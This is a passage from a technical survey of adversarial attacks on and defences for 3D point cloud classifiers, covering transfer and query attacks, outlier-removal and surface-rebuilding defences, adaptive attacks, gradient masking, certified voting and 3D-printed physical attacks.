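| Attack | PointNet → PointNet++ | PointNet → DGCNN | DGCNN → PointNet | DGCNN → PointNet++ |
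|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 10.4% | 6.8% | 9.2% | 31.2% |
| GeoA³ | 19.6% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| AdvPC | 27.6% | 22.4% | 19.6% | 64.4% |
| PF-Attack | 61.5% | 24.8% | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| CFG | 80.6% | 39.3% | 29.3% | 88.9% |

An attack's success rate depends as much on the victim model as on the attack method. Adversarial examples that CFG generates on DGCNN fool PointNet++ three times as often as they fool PointNet, although PointNet is the simplest of the networks. Pang and colleagues copied the success rates for AdvPC, PF-Attack and 3D-Adv from the PF-Attack paper, so part of CFG's lead over them could come from differences between the trained victim models.

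These budgets are large. A shift of 0.18 is 9% of the width of an object with radius 1, and more than three times the usual distance between neighbouring points. Papers on transfer also often use ε = 0.45, almost a quarter of the object's width. Averaged over all pairs of source and victim models, CFG's success rate rises from 53.1% at the smaller budget to 63.6% at the larger one, and PF-Attack's rises from 40.2% to 46.8%.

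3D-Adv's result barely changes, from 12.2% to 12.6%. The attack searches for the smallest successful shift, so allowing larger shifts does not help it. This supports the view that Xiang and colleagues' weak results came partly from their attack's objective, not only from the nature of 3D models.

### Changing the shape instead of single points

AdvPC uses an autoencoder to test its changes. Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 describe the object with a smaller set of controls, change those, and compute the new points from them. Each control moves many points at once, so the attack cannot easily produce the scattered shifts that work against only one network.

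#### Spheres inside the object

*Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a shape as a union of the largest spheres that fit inside it. For a long cylinder, the spheres' centres lie along its axis and every sphere has the cylinder's radius. Enlarging one sphere makes the cylinder bulge there, and moving a few centres sideways bends it.

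The MAT-Adv attack uses an autoencoder that turns a point cloud into 128 spheres, each with a position, a radius and additional features. The attacker changes the spheres, and the decoder places eight points per sphere to form a new cloud of 1,024 points. At each step, the attack leaves a random half of the spheres unchanged so that it doesn't depend on one particular combination.

Because the decoder rebuilds the whole cloud, the rebuilding alone could cause classification errors. Tang and colleagues checked this by classifying clouds that had been rebuilt but not attacked. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points for each of the four networks, so rebuilding alone can't explain the transfer rates.

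The next table shows their results for ε = 0.18 on ShapeNet Part, a collection of objects in 16 classes. The results cover only objects that the victim model classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | PointNet, as source | PointNet → PointNet++ | PointNet → DGCNN | DGCNN → PointNet | DGCNN → PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | 100.0% | 15.0% | 11.9% | 14.0% | 27.4% |
| AOF | 100.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.6% |
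| PF-Attack | 51.3% | 15.1% | 10.4% | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| MAT-Adv | 81.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 21.1% | 25.8% |

MAT-Adv transfers best in three of the four cases but fools its source model less often than AdvPC or AOF do. PF-Attack does much worse here than in the experiments of Pang and colleagues, where it fooled PointNet++ 61.5% of the time. The two experiments used different data, but PF-Attack also fooled its source model only about half the time here, compared with 100% there, so this version may be weaker than the one they tested.

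When attacks are generated on DGCNN and tested on PointNet, the highest success rate at ε = 0.18 is 21.1% on ShapeNet Part and 29.3% (for CFG) on ModelNet40, so an attacker limited to this budget would fail on most objects for this pair. At ε = 0.45, MAT-Adv reaches 44.2% on ShapeNet Part and 75.2% on ModelNet10.

#### A cage around the object

Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, borrow a technique from computer animation. CageAttack wraps the object in a closed mesh of triangles, the cage, and writes every point as a weighted average of the cage's corners:

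p<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> λ<sub>ij</sub> c<sub>j</sub>

The weights λ<sub>ij</sub> are never negative and add up to 1 for each point. When the attacker moves the corners c<sub>j</sub>, the points move with them. If a point has a weight of 0.4 for one corner and that corner moves by 0.1, the point moves by 0.04. Its neighbours have similar weights, so they move by nearly the same amount and the surface stays smooth. To build the cage, the method starts with a sphere around the object, divides the triangles more finely where the shape is dense or strongly curved, and then fits the cage to the surface.

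On ModelNet40, CageAttack's examples generated against PointNet fooled DGCNN 68.6% of the time, and those generated against DGCNN fooled PointNet 78.0% and PointNet++ 84.5% of the time. These rates are not comparable with those in the two tables above, because Tang and colleagues set every attack to its highest success rate on the source model, without a common limit on how far the points could move. In this setup, even 3D-Adv's examples from DGCNN fooled PointNet 24.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% under the budget of 0.18.

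Deforming the whole shape doesn't guarantee transfer. When attacks are made on DGCNN, MeshAttack, which deforms a mesh of the object, does about as well as CageAttack, with success rates of 75.4% on PointNet and 83.8% on PointNet++. HiT-Adv, which deforms selected regions, reaches only about 11% on the same two models. CageAttack does much worse on ShapeNet Part, where its success rate from PointNet to DGCNN is 24.1%.

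Tang and colleagues argue that a natural-looking deformation needs no strict limit, because people won't suspect it. In their user study, ten people looked at 100 objects and chose the most plausible of five altered versions of each. They picked CageAttack's version 64.0% of the time, but the five did not include MeshAttack, its closest rival for transfer. The study also doesn't show whether people would find the deformed objects normal on their own.

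#### A few shared directions

*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) introduces CoSA, which reduces the attacker's freedom still further. An autoencoder turns each cloud into a code of 384 numbers. For every class, the method groups the codes of many objects and keeps the centre of each group as a prototype, roughly a typical chair or a typical lamp. It then approximates the object's code by a weighted mixture of a few prototypes from its class:

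z ≈ D α

where the columns of D are the prototypes and α contains the weights. The attack leaves α alone and changes the prototypes to D + UΓ. The columns of U are a small number of directions in the space of codes, and Γ sets how far each prototype moves along each of them. The decoder turns the new mixture into points, and a final step clips the points to the budget.

The attack adjusts U and Γ together until the altered object fools the source model. If U has two columns, then for any given U, the object's code and every prototype of its class can move only within the same two-dimensional plane. The attack can turn this plane as it searches, so it has more than two degrees of freedom. Only the autoencoder and the prototypes are derived from the shapes alone, without any classifier. Changes built from them are meant to correspond to differences that all classifiers use. The paper reports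 that CoSA consistently transfers better than earlier attacks. The autoencoder may account for part of the gain, since its decoder produces every altered cloud.

### Scanned objects and newer victims

Transfer rates depend heavily on the data. *Compact Subspace Perspective* tests an older attack that keeps neighbouring points close together. At ε = 0.18, the attack transfers from PointNet to DGCNN 6.0% of the time on ModelNet40 and 49.3% of the time on the scanned objects of ScanObjectNN. Pang and colleagues also found higher rates on scans. They attribute this to the classifiers, which perform worse on noisy and incomplete shapes, rather than to better attacks.

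PF-Attack also comes much closer to MAT-Adv on the scans than on ShapeNet Part. At ε = 0.18, MAT-Adv has the higher success rate for eight of the twelve pairs of source and victim models that Tang and colleagues tested, and PF-Attack has the higher rate for the other four. The victim is PointNet in three of those four, including the transfer from DGCNN to PointNet, where PF-Attack succeeds 41.2% of the time and MAT-Adv 22.7%.

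Newer classifiers are not always harder to fool. CFG's examples, made on PointNet at the same budget, fooled Point Transformer on 65.6% of the ModelNet40 objects but PCT, another transformer, on only 30.4%. MAT-Adv's examples, made on DGCNN, fooled PCT on 21.8% of the ShapeNet Part objects and Mamba3D, a 2024 design, on 60.1%. AdvPC, an attack from 2020, fooled Mamba3D 52.2% of the time, so MAT-Adv's high rate on Mamba3D is mostly due to that model's weakness rather than to progress in attacks.

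These victim models all classify objects into a fixed list of classes. The four papers from 2025 and 2026 don't report results for large 3D models pretrained on broad collections of shapes, so their rates can't be used to predict how such models would perform under attack.

### Querying the victim

An attacker who can query the victim model doesn't need a source model, because the gradient can be estimated from the queries. This works on point coordinates much as it does on pixels, but takes fewer queries because point clouds have fewer values. At two queries per value, a full estimate takes 6,144 queries for a cloud of 1,024 points, compared with 301,056 for a 224 × 224 colour image. An attack with 50 steps would still need about 307,000 queries, so attackers have good reason to use rougher estimates.

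Many of these queries would also be wasted on basic PointNet, because about 58% of the points supply no maximum to the max-pooling layer, and moving any one of them slightly leaves the scores unchanged. The attacker can then skip these points at the next step, although some may become critical once others have moved. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's removal attack tests points by deleting them one at a time, so it needs about 2,048 queries to examine a cloud of 2,048 points once.

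Pang and colleagues cite two more specialised query attacks. Huang and colleagues, who developed SI-Adv, use a map of how sensitive the classifier is to each point and keep the points' movements on the surface. 3DHacker (2023) attacks classifiers that return only a label. It uses the shapes' frequency components to construct point clouds on the decision boundary, and is a 3D counterpart to the Boundary Attack on images. Such methods need many queries, which Pang and colleagues give as a reason to prefer transfer attacks.

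## Defences, and whether point cloud networks are more robust

A defender can change the input before it reaches the network, or change the network itself. Naderi and Bajić sort 3D defences along these lines. Liu and colleagues tried both kinds in 2019 and concluded that point cloud networks are easier to defend than image networks. They gave three reasons:

- **Regular spacing.** The points of a clean cloud come from an even sampling of a surface, so a point far from its neighbours is probably the attacker's work.
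- **Spare points.** A defender can delete a suspicious point without destroying the shape, whereas an image classifier needs a value for every pixel.
- **Hidden points.** Max pooling gives non-critical points a zero gradient, so a gradient attack leaves them in place. If the defender deletes the points that moved, the hidden ones supply the maxima instead and still describe the object.

They ran no experiments on images, so the comparison is an argument and not a measurement.

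### Outlier removal

Their best defence was a filter. For each point i, the defender computes d<sub>i</sub>, the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

d<sub>i</sub> > μ + α · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud. Liu and colleagues used k = 10 and α = 1.

Suppose 99 points have an average distance of 0.04 and the attacker has pulled one more out to 0.30. Then μ is about 0.043, σ is about 0.026, and the filter's threshold is about 0.068, so it deletes only the outlier. But the threshold depends on the attacked cloud. With ten outliers at 0.30 among 100 points, it rises to about 0.14, and the filter would keep a point at 0.12.

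The table gives PointNet's error rates on the 16 clearly different classes, counting only clouds that the undefended network classified correctly. The last column shows the results for a cruder filter that deletes the 100 points with the largest gradients.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outlier removal | Removal of salient points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
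| Whole-cloud rule, one step | 39.8% | 7.3% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Whole-cloud rule, 10 steps | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| The same with norm clipping | 45.2% | 32.6% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Per-point rule, 10 steps | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| Saliency attack, 10 moves | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% |

Outlier removal gives the best result against every attack in the table, though it lowers accuracy on clean clouds by 2.6 percentage points. It works even against the clipped attack, which creates few outliers because it moves each point by no more than the usual spacing between points. The filter must therefore do something besides removing outliers.

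The comparison with adversarial training is uneven, because the attacks on the adversarially trained network seem to have used that network's own gradients, while Liu and colleagues describe no attack designed to account for the filter. Their transfer test allows a fairer comparison, because its ten-step examples came from the ordinary PointNet. About 8.7% of those attacked clouds also fooled the adversarially trained network, compared with 16.2% for outlier removal, so adversarial training may well be the better defence against an attacker who knows of neither. Liu and colleagues also trained only on one-step examples, the weaker form of adversarial training.

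### Adding points back

*DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) puts the same filter, with k = 2 and α = 1.1, in front of an upsampling network. The filter is meant to delete points the attacker added or moved. The upsampler is meant to fill the gaps by using the remaining points to produce 2,048 points spread evenly over the surface they outline.

The table shows PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40. The shifted and added points come from the attacks of Xiang and colleagues, and the deletions from the saliency attack of Zheng and colleagues.

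| Defence | No attack | Shifted points | Added points (Hausdorff) | 200 points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 0.7% | 12.7% | 39.1% |
| Delete 500 points at random | 83.0% | 64.7% | 58.8% | 35.1% |
| Outlier removal | 86.5% | 81.4% | 59.8% | 36.8% |
| Upsampling only | 87.5% | 23.9% | 17.6% | 48.1% |
| DUP-Net (both) | 86.3% | 84.5% | 62.7% | 43.7% |

Nearly all of the benefit against shifted points comes from the filter. Deleting half the cloud at random, without trying to find the altered points, already restores accuracy to 64.7% (second row). Smallest-change attacks stop just over the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push their examples back. This probably also explains why outlier removal worked on clouds without outliers.

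Against deletion, the filter makes matters worse by removing more of a damaged shape, and the upsampler does better alone.

Doubling the number of points also harms networks that rely on neighbourhoods. Zhou and colleagues shifted points in clouds to fool PointNet, then tested the clouds on DGCNN, which classified 91.2% of them correctly without a defence but only 40.7% with DUP-Net. The defence therefore reduced accuracy far more than the transferred attack did.

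### Rebuilding the surface

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *IF-Defense*, aimed to undo changes that leave no outliers, such as points that slide along the surface or a missing part. They use an implicit function network, which turns a cloud into a short code and then, for any location in space, estimates the probability that it lies inside the object. They trained it on clean shapes only. The defence has three steps:

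1. Remove outliers with the usual filter.
2. Compute the shape's code from the remaining points.
3. Move the points for 200 iterations to minimise two losses. One pulls each point to where the estimated probability is 0.2, which they treat as the surface. The other pushes neighbouring points apart so that they cover the surface evenly.

An earlier version built a complete mesh from the estimated surface and sampled new points from it. In one example the mesh was missing a chair's legs, and PointNet labelled the result a monitor. Moving the existing points avoids this, because the probability is nearly constant around a leg that the surface-estimating network has missed. The surface loss therefore has almost no gradient there, and the points stay where they were.

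The next table gives accuracy for PointNet. The neighbour-distance attack penalises points that move away from their neighbours, AdvPC is the transfer attack that uses an autoencoder, and LG-GAN uses a generative network to produce a point cloud targeted at a chosen wrong label.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outlier removal | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.3% | 87.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
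| Shifted points | 0.0% | 25.4% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| Neighbour distance | 8.5% | 19.2% | 76.6% | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| AdvPC | 0.0% | 12.4% | 75.5% | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| 200 points deleted | 40.2% | 49.0% | 42.6% | 46.9% | 64.6% |
| LG-GAN | 4.4% | 5.0% | 34.9% | 35.8% | 48.1% |

IF-Defense leads in every row with an attack, most clearly where the shape itself has changed. It also works better with DGCNN, which keeps 89.2% accuracy on clean clouds with IF-Defense but 53.5% with DUP-Net. Part of the lead may come from training, since Wu and colleagues trained the classifiers on restored clouds as well as clean ones. Without restored clouds in training, accuracy on clean clouds fell by up to 5 points.

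Adversarial training looks poor in this table, but it was the only defence the attacker knew about, according to a footnote. The other columns give results for attackers who didn't know a filter was in place. Zhou and colleagues made the same assumption when they tested DUP-Net.

### Attacks that allow for the defence

An adaptive attack drops that assumption. Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, built something close to the filter's rule into the loss. Besides a Carlini and Wagner loss and a Chamfer penalty, the attacker minimises

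(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>

where d<sub>i</sub> is now the average squared distance to the neighbours, and w<sub>i</sub> is 1 if d<sub>i</sub> exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Only points that a filter might delete add to the penalty. Each step also uses a new random subset of the points, so the example doesn't depend on any exact set of them, and the wrong class has to lead by 15 logits before the classification loss stops rewarding further change.

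They attacked PointNet++. Because they also wanted to print the objects, they rebuilt a mesh from each altered cloud, then sampled points from the mesh and classified those. The table gives success rates. With α = 0, the filter deletes every point whose distance to its neighbours is above average.

| Wrong class | Without filter | k = 2, α = 1 | k = 10, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 95.3% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
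| Second most likely | 92.1% | 95.5% | 82.5% |
| Random | 60.8% | 67.4% | 43.1% |

The network classifies 4.7% of the objects correctly before filtering and at most 1.6% after it. It would be strange if a filter helped a targeted attack, so the columns may describe different point clouds. Before the mesh was rebuilt, attacks with random targets succeeded 71.7% of the time on average, and a small drop to 67.4% would make sense. Either way, even the harsh filter stops few of the untargeted attacks. Voting over ten rotated copies worked better against attacks with random targets, cutting their success rate from 60.8% to 29.8%.

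Wu and colleagues got a very different result with their own version of this attack. After outlier removal, PointNet++ still classified 61.4% of the clouds correctly, and PointNet 76.6%. They chose target classes at random, which is the hardest case for the attacker, and may have used a margin smaller than 15 logits. The neighbour-distance loss alone evidently doesn't guarantee that an example will still fool the network after outlier removal.

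#### Sending gradients through the filter

Zhou and colleagues had relied on the filter to stop white-box attackers, because deleting a point is not differentiable. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) got around this by treating the filter as a mask. At each step the attacker runs the filter, notes which points remain, and passes only those through the upsampler and the classifier, both of which are differentiable. The gradient then reaches every point the filter kept, and the attacker moves those points before the next step.

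This treats the set of remaining points as fixed during each step, the same simplification that Tao and colleagues called a lagged gradient in sparse convolution. There it weakened the attack badly, but here it was good enough:

| Attack | PointNet alone | With upsampler | DUP-Net | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| Carlini and Wagner, aimed at PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
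| The same, aimed at upsampler and PointNet | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| The same, aimed at all of DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.4% | – |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% | – |

DUP-Net's accuracy falls from 84.5% to zero when the attack targets the whole pipeline. The defence still makes the attack harder, since the perturbation's norm is about twice as large. That norm, 1.62, would move each of 1,024 points by 0.05 if spread evenly, which is roughly the distance between neighbouring points. Sun and colleagues call the results barely distinguishable from the attacks on the upsampler, but they base this comparison on pictures.

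The PGD rows are stronger evidence against the defence. With a limit of 0.01 per coordinate, a point moves by at most 0.017, well under the usual spacing between points, so there are hardly any outliers to remove, and accuracy still drops to 5.4%. The text calls this attack naive, which suggests that it ignored the defence, although a caption describes the PGD attack on DUP-Net as adaptive. The argument from regular spacing therefore holds only for attacks that pull points away from the surface. Smooth deformations, which Tang and colleagues call undefendable, also evade the defence by creating few outliers.

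#### Turning a detector against itself

GvG-PointNet++ uses each local region of the cloud to predict where the centre of the whole object lies, and discards the features of any region whose prediction is too far off. Its designers tested it with an attack that targeted only the classification loss. Sun and colleagues added the error of the centre predictions to the attack's loss, and also tried attacking those predictions alone.

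| What the attacker targets | Accuracy, L∞ budget 0.01 | Accuracy, L∞ budget 0.05 | Accuracy, L2 budget 0.08 per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 30.6% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| Classification without upsetting the centre predictions | 20.1% | 2.2% | 7.5% |
| Centre predictions only | 17.9% | 0.0% | 8.5% |

In the last row, the attacker spoils the centre predictions instead of trying to change the label directly. The network then discards most of its features, and too few remain to classify the object.

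Unlike most inventors of defences, Wu and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on their own, IF-Defense. The attack distorts the implicit function's estimate of the surface and lowers PointNet's accuracy from 87.6% to 65.9%, and DGCNN's from 89.2% to 61.8%. These figures probably overstate the defence's robustness, because the attack doesn't use the classifier's loss. Wu and colleagues judged the filter and the 200 iterations of point movement impossible to differentiate, but Sun and colleagues' mask solves this problem for the filter, and an attacker could approximate the iterations or estimate gradients from queries.

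### Gradient masking in weight-space classifiers

Putting a long optimisation before a classifier can make the classifier look robust by hiding its gradient. The weight-space classifiers of Shor and colleagues are a clear example. A small network is fitted to each input, and the classifier reads that network's parameters. An attacker who changes a pixel has to predict how the change will affect the fit, which means passing the gradient back through all ten fitting steps for an image.

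Shor and colleagues used no adversarial training. Their classifier got 97.6% of unaltered MNIST digits right, and the table gives its accuracy under attack.

| Attack | ε = 4/256 | ε = 16/256 | ε = 32/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD through all ten fitting steps | 94.9% | 86.6% | 80.3% |
| PGD through five fitting steps at a time | 93.9% | 82.1% | 69.8% |
| AutoAttack | 96.8% | 90.2% | 44.0% |
| PGD that skips the fitting steps in the gradient | 9.5% | 8.7% | 7.6% |

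The classifier shows two typical signs of gradient masking. PGD is a stronger attack when it follows the gradient through fewer steps, although the complete gradient should be more accurate. AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, cuts accuracy to 44.0% at the largest budget. With full PGD alone, the classifier would seem to withstand quite large changes.

The decisive result is in the last row, where the attacker runs the fitting normally to get a prediction but computes the gradient as if the fitting left the input unchanged. (Some conversion must be involved, because a digit has 784 pixels and the fitted vector has 512 numbers.) This crude gradient lowers accuracy far more than the exact one. Shor and colleagues say the remaining accuracy is still much higher than ordinary classifiers usually retain, but with ten digits to choose from, random guessing would get 10%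 right. Oddly, making the attacker's budget eight times larger hardly changes the result. It would be worth checking how much accuracy falls under random changes of the same size.

They conclude that the classifiers resist gradient attacks because their gradients are obscured, but this explanation undermines the claim of resistance. The remaining obstacle is practical, because attacking through the fitting steps took 100 times as long as classifying an image.

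#### The voxel results

The evidence on voxel grids is more limited. With 200 flipped cells, the four versions of the Binary Voxel Attack reduced accuracy from 73.4% to between 41.0% and 61.3%. The strongest version, which works on the fitted parameters and then converts the result back into a grid, had been almost useless on MNIST, leaving 95.7% accuracy at the largest budget. Because the ranking of attacks changes this much between datasets, it's hard to trust that any of them comes close to the worst case.

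Shor and colleagues did not run full PGD or AutoAttack on the voxel classifier, because fitting a grid took 500 steps and backpropagating through all of them would have needed about 85 gigabytes of memory. They report the attack that skips the fitting steps only for the two image datasets, although it would have avoided this memory problem. The 41.0% is therefore only an upper limit on the classifier's robustness, and the method that broke the digit classifier might lower it a good deal.

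### Adversarial training and the pooling layer

Adversarial training doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker. Sun and colleagues trained PointNets without alignment networks on 7-step PGD examples that moved each coordinate by at most 0.05, then tested them against 200-step PGD with the same limit. The networks differed only in their pooling layer.

| Pooling | No attack | Under PGD |
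|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| SoftPool (sorting) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym (sorting) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Max pooling does badly because each channel learns from only one of the 1,024 points at a time. Liu and colleagues had considered this an advantage because it hides the other points from the attacker, but it also hides them from the defender's training.

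Median pooling is the least robust choice, even though a few extreme values don't affect a median. PGD needs many more steps to raise the loss of a network with median pooling, so the 7-step adversarial examples used in training were weak, and the network never learned to resist strong ones. In a further test, its accuracy was still falling after 1,000 steps, while the accuracy of the other networks had mostly levelled off by step 200.

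Sun and colleagues designed DeepSym, which sorts the values in each channel and passes the sorted list through a small trained network. If three points have the values 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 in one channel, the list is (0.9, 0.5, 0.4). Max pooling amounts to giving these the weights (1, 0, 0), and summing amounts to giving them the weights (1, 1, 1). DeepSym learns its own way of combining them, and the result still doesn't depend on the order of the points.

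DeepSym's accuracy under attack rose to 47.0% when it was trained on 20-step adversarial examples without random rotations, compared with 18.5% for max pooling. Black-box attacks limited to 2,000 queries left its accuracy above 72%, so the white-box attacks were stronger, as expected if the gradients are informative. This check is fairly weak, because 2,000 queries are too few for even one full gradient estimate. Sun and colleagues also left out PointNet++ and DGCNN, whose neighbour search is not differentiable and would, they say, make adversarial training ineffective.

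The 47.0% dates from 2020, so it shouldn't be taken as the current record, but it allows a rough check of the claim about images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best image models now keep over 70%. A coordinate limit of 0.05 and a brightness limit of 8/255 have no common scale, so these numbers can't show which kind of network is more robust. But they don't suggest that point clouds are easier to defend, and the large advantage that Liu and colleagues saw came from a defence that an informed attacker can bypass.

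### Certified defences

Every accuracy figure above could fall if someone finds a better attack. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label. Sun and colleagues cite one for point clouds, PointGuard (2021), whose limit applies only to the number of modified points.

Voting can provide this kind of guarantee. Suppose the defender classifies a huge number of random 16-point subsets and returns the most common label. If the attacker has modified 10 of 1,024 points, a subset avoids all of them with probability about (1,014/1,024)<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.85, so at most 15% of the votes can change. Moving all of those votes from the leading class to its rival would reduce the lead by 30 percentage points. A larger lead is therefore safe whatever the attacker did to those 10 points, including moving them a long way.

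The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of altered points grows. The cooperative attack of Tang and colleagues moved an average of 34 points on PointNet, which would affect about 42% of the subsets, so the leading class would need a lead of 84 percentage points. PGD moved 1,003 of the 1,024 points, so almost every subset would contain altered points and the proof would guarantee nothing, however small the movements were. Attacks like this call for a certificate that limits how far points move instead of how many move.

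Sun and colleagues dismiss certified methods as unhelpful in practice because they often give only a lower bound on robustness. A lower bound is useful to a defender if it's high enough, and the broken defences above had no such bound.

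## Attacks on scanned objects and LiDAR

Most of the attacks described so far alter a file. An attacker who can't reach the file has to alter the object itself, and a scanner then takes its own sample of points from the surface. Only changes to the surface survive this step. The new sample undoes any attack that only slides points along the surface, and it restores deleted points. Added points that float in mid-air can't be 3D-printed.

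To print an altered cloud, the attacker must first rebuild a closed mesh from it. Tsai and colleagues did this in their tests against outlier removal. They sampled the 10,000 points on the mesh nearest to the altered cloud and gave random subsets of 1,024 to PointNet++. They also tried 10,000 random points from the mesh. The table averages the success rates over six object classes.

| Wrong class | Altered cloud | Rebuilt mesh, nearest points | Rebuilt mesh, random points |
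|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 99.9% | 95.3% | 50.2% |
| Second most likely | 97.2% | 92.1% | 46.8% |
| Random | 71.7% | 60.8% | 6.8% |

Rebuilding the surface weakens the attack only slightly, but random sampling weakens it a lot. A scan is more like random sampling, since it can't favour points near the altered cloud. The attack's success rates against outlier removal are therefore probably too optimistic for scanned objects. Tsai and colleagues suggest that many adversarial examples rely on an uneven density of points in sensitive regions, which random sampling removes. How much the attack weakens also depends on the object. With random points, untargeted attacks still worked on 92.5% of bottles but only 15.6% of monitors.

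Tsai and colleagues then 3D-printed ten altered objects, scanned them with an EinScan-SE desktop scanner and sampled 50,000 points from each scan. Seven still fooled PointNet++. Most failures were complex objects, where the scan lost most of the points, or objects such as bowls and cups, whose insides are hard to scan. Ten objects are too few to estimate a reliable success rate. They also give no accuracy for unaltered prints, so ordinary scanning errors may account for some of the seven successes.

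### Optimising over random transformations

Printed pictures have a similar problem, because every photograph of them has a different angle, lighting and camera noise. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made this variation part of the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), solves

maximise E<sub>t</sub>[log P(y′ | t(x′))] − λ · E<sub>t</sub>[d(t(x′), t(x))]

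Here t is a random transformation such as a rotation, t(x′) is what the classifier receives, y′ is the target class, and d measures the visible difference from the original. E<sub>t</sub> is the average over transformations. At each step, the attacker draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and updates x′ using the average gradient.

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to the colours of 3D models. They printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos and correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photos and correctly in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so printing and photography alone can't explain the errors. The attack didn't change the objects' shapes, so a scanner that records only coordinates would not capture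 the changes.

To attack a classifier that uses only shape, the attacker can optimise the corners of a mesh instead. Each random transformation can then include three operations:

1. **Resampling.** A random point on a triangle is p = av<sub>1</sub> + bv<sub>2</sub> + cv<sub>3</sub>, where the v's are the corners and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The gradient passes back to the corners in the same proportions. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first corner receives half of it.
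2. **Rotation.** The attacker multiplies every point by a random rotation matrix, which is differentiable.
3. **Sensor noise.** Each point shifts by a small random amount. The attacker can also delete a random patch to imitate a gap in the scan.

A change that helps the attack with only one set of points tends to average out over many samples, while a bulge or dent affects every sample that includes that part of the surface.

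### Searching for the worst transformation

An attack with a good average can still fail in some poses. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore replaced the average over random transformations with a search for the most harmful ones, a method they call MaxOT. In this example, three possible changes to a mesh raise the target's score by different amounts in three poses:

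| Change | Pose 1 | Pose 2 | Pose 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.33 | −1.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.50 | −0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

An attack that considers only the first pose chooses A, EOT chooses B, and a worst-case attack chooses C. If the target class needs a rise of 0.8 to win, A works in one pose, B in two and C in all three. MaxOT looks for several bad transformations because a single search can get stuck at a local maximum. It adjusts each transformation's parameters, such as the rotation angles, along the gradient, and uses the results of earlier searches to choose where to start the next.

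Miao and colleagues optimise the mesh directly, with a penalty on changes in curvature, so they don't have to rebuild a surface from points. This seems to make the attack much more successful. In a test without rotations, their targeted attack succeeded against PointNet on 98.5% of objects, compared with 14.8% for the attack of Tsai and colleagues and 19.7% for GeoA³. GeoA³ had reached 100% on PointNet when its designers classified the altered clouds directly.

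The next table gives success rates under simulated rotations and after printing.

| Test | EOT | MaxOT |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet, simulated | 76.2% | 82.5% |
| PointNet++, simulated | 74.3% | 84.1% |
| DGCNN, simulated | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| PointNet, printed and scanned | 72.4% | 80.1% |

For the last row, Miao and colleagues printed 50 meshes from MaxOT and the 50 corresponding meshes from EOT, and scanned all 100 with an EinScan-SE. They conclude that printing hardly weakens the attack. The small drops in success rate fit that conclusion, but the simulated rates come from the full set of objects rather than the 50 printed ones. With 50 objects, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the real loss could be noticeably larger, or zero. They did not test printed objects against PointNet++ or DGCNN.

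An attacker can print just the altered part of an object. In 2025, Tang and colleagues printed the region altered by their cooperative attack as a separate patch and attached it to a clean printed object. They report that the classifier correctly labelled scans of the clean objects but consistently misclassified scans of the patched ones.

### Simulating a LiDAR

A desktop scanner records an object up close and from many sides, while a LiDAR on a car sends out laser beams at fixed angles and mostly records the surfaces that face it. The Velodyne HDL-64E, which recorded the KITTI scans, has rows of beams about 0.4° apart. At 20 metres, the rows are 14 cm apart, so only about seven of them hit an object one metre tall. The attacker also faces a detector instead of a classifier. A detector takes in a whole street scene and outputs a box with a confidence score for each object it finds.

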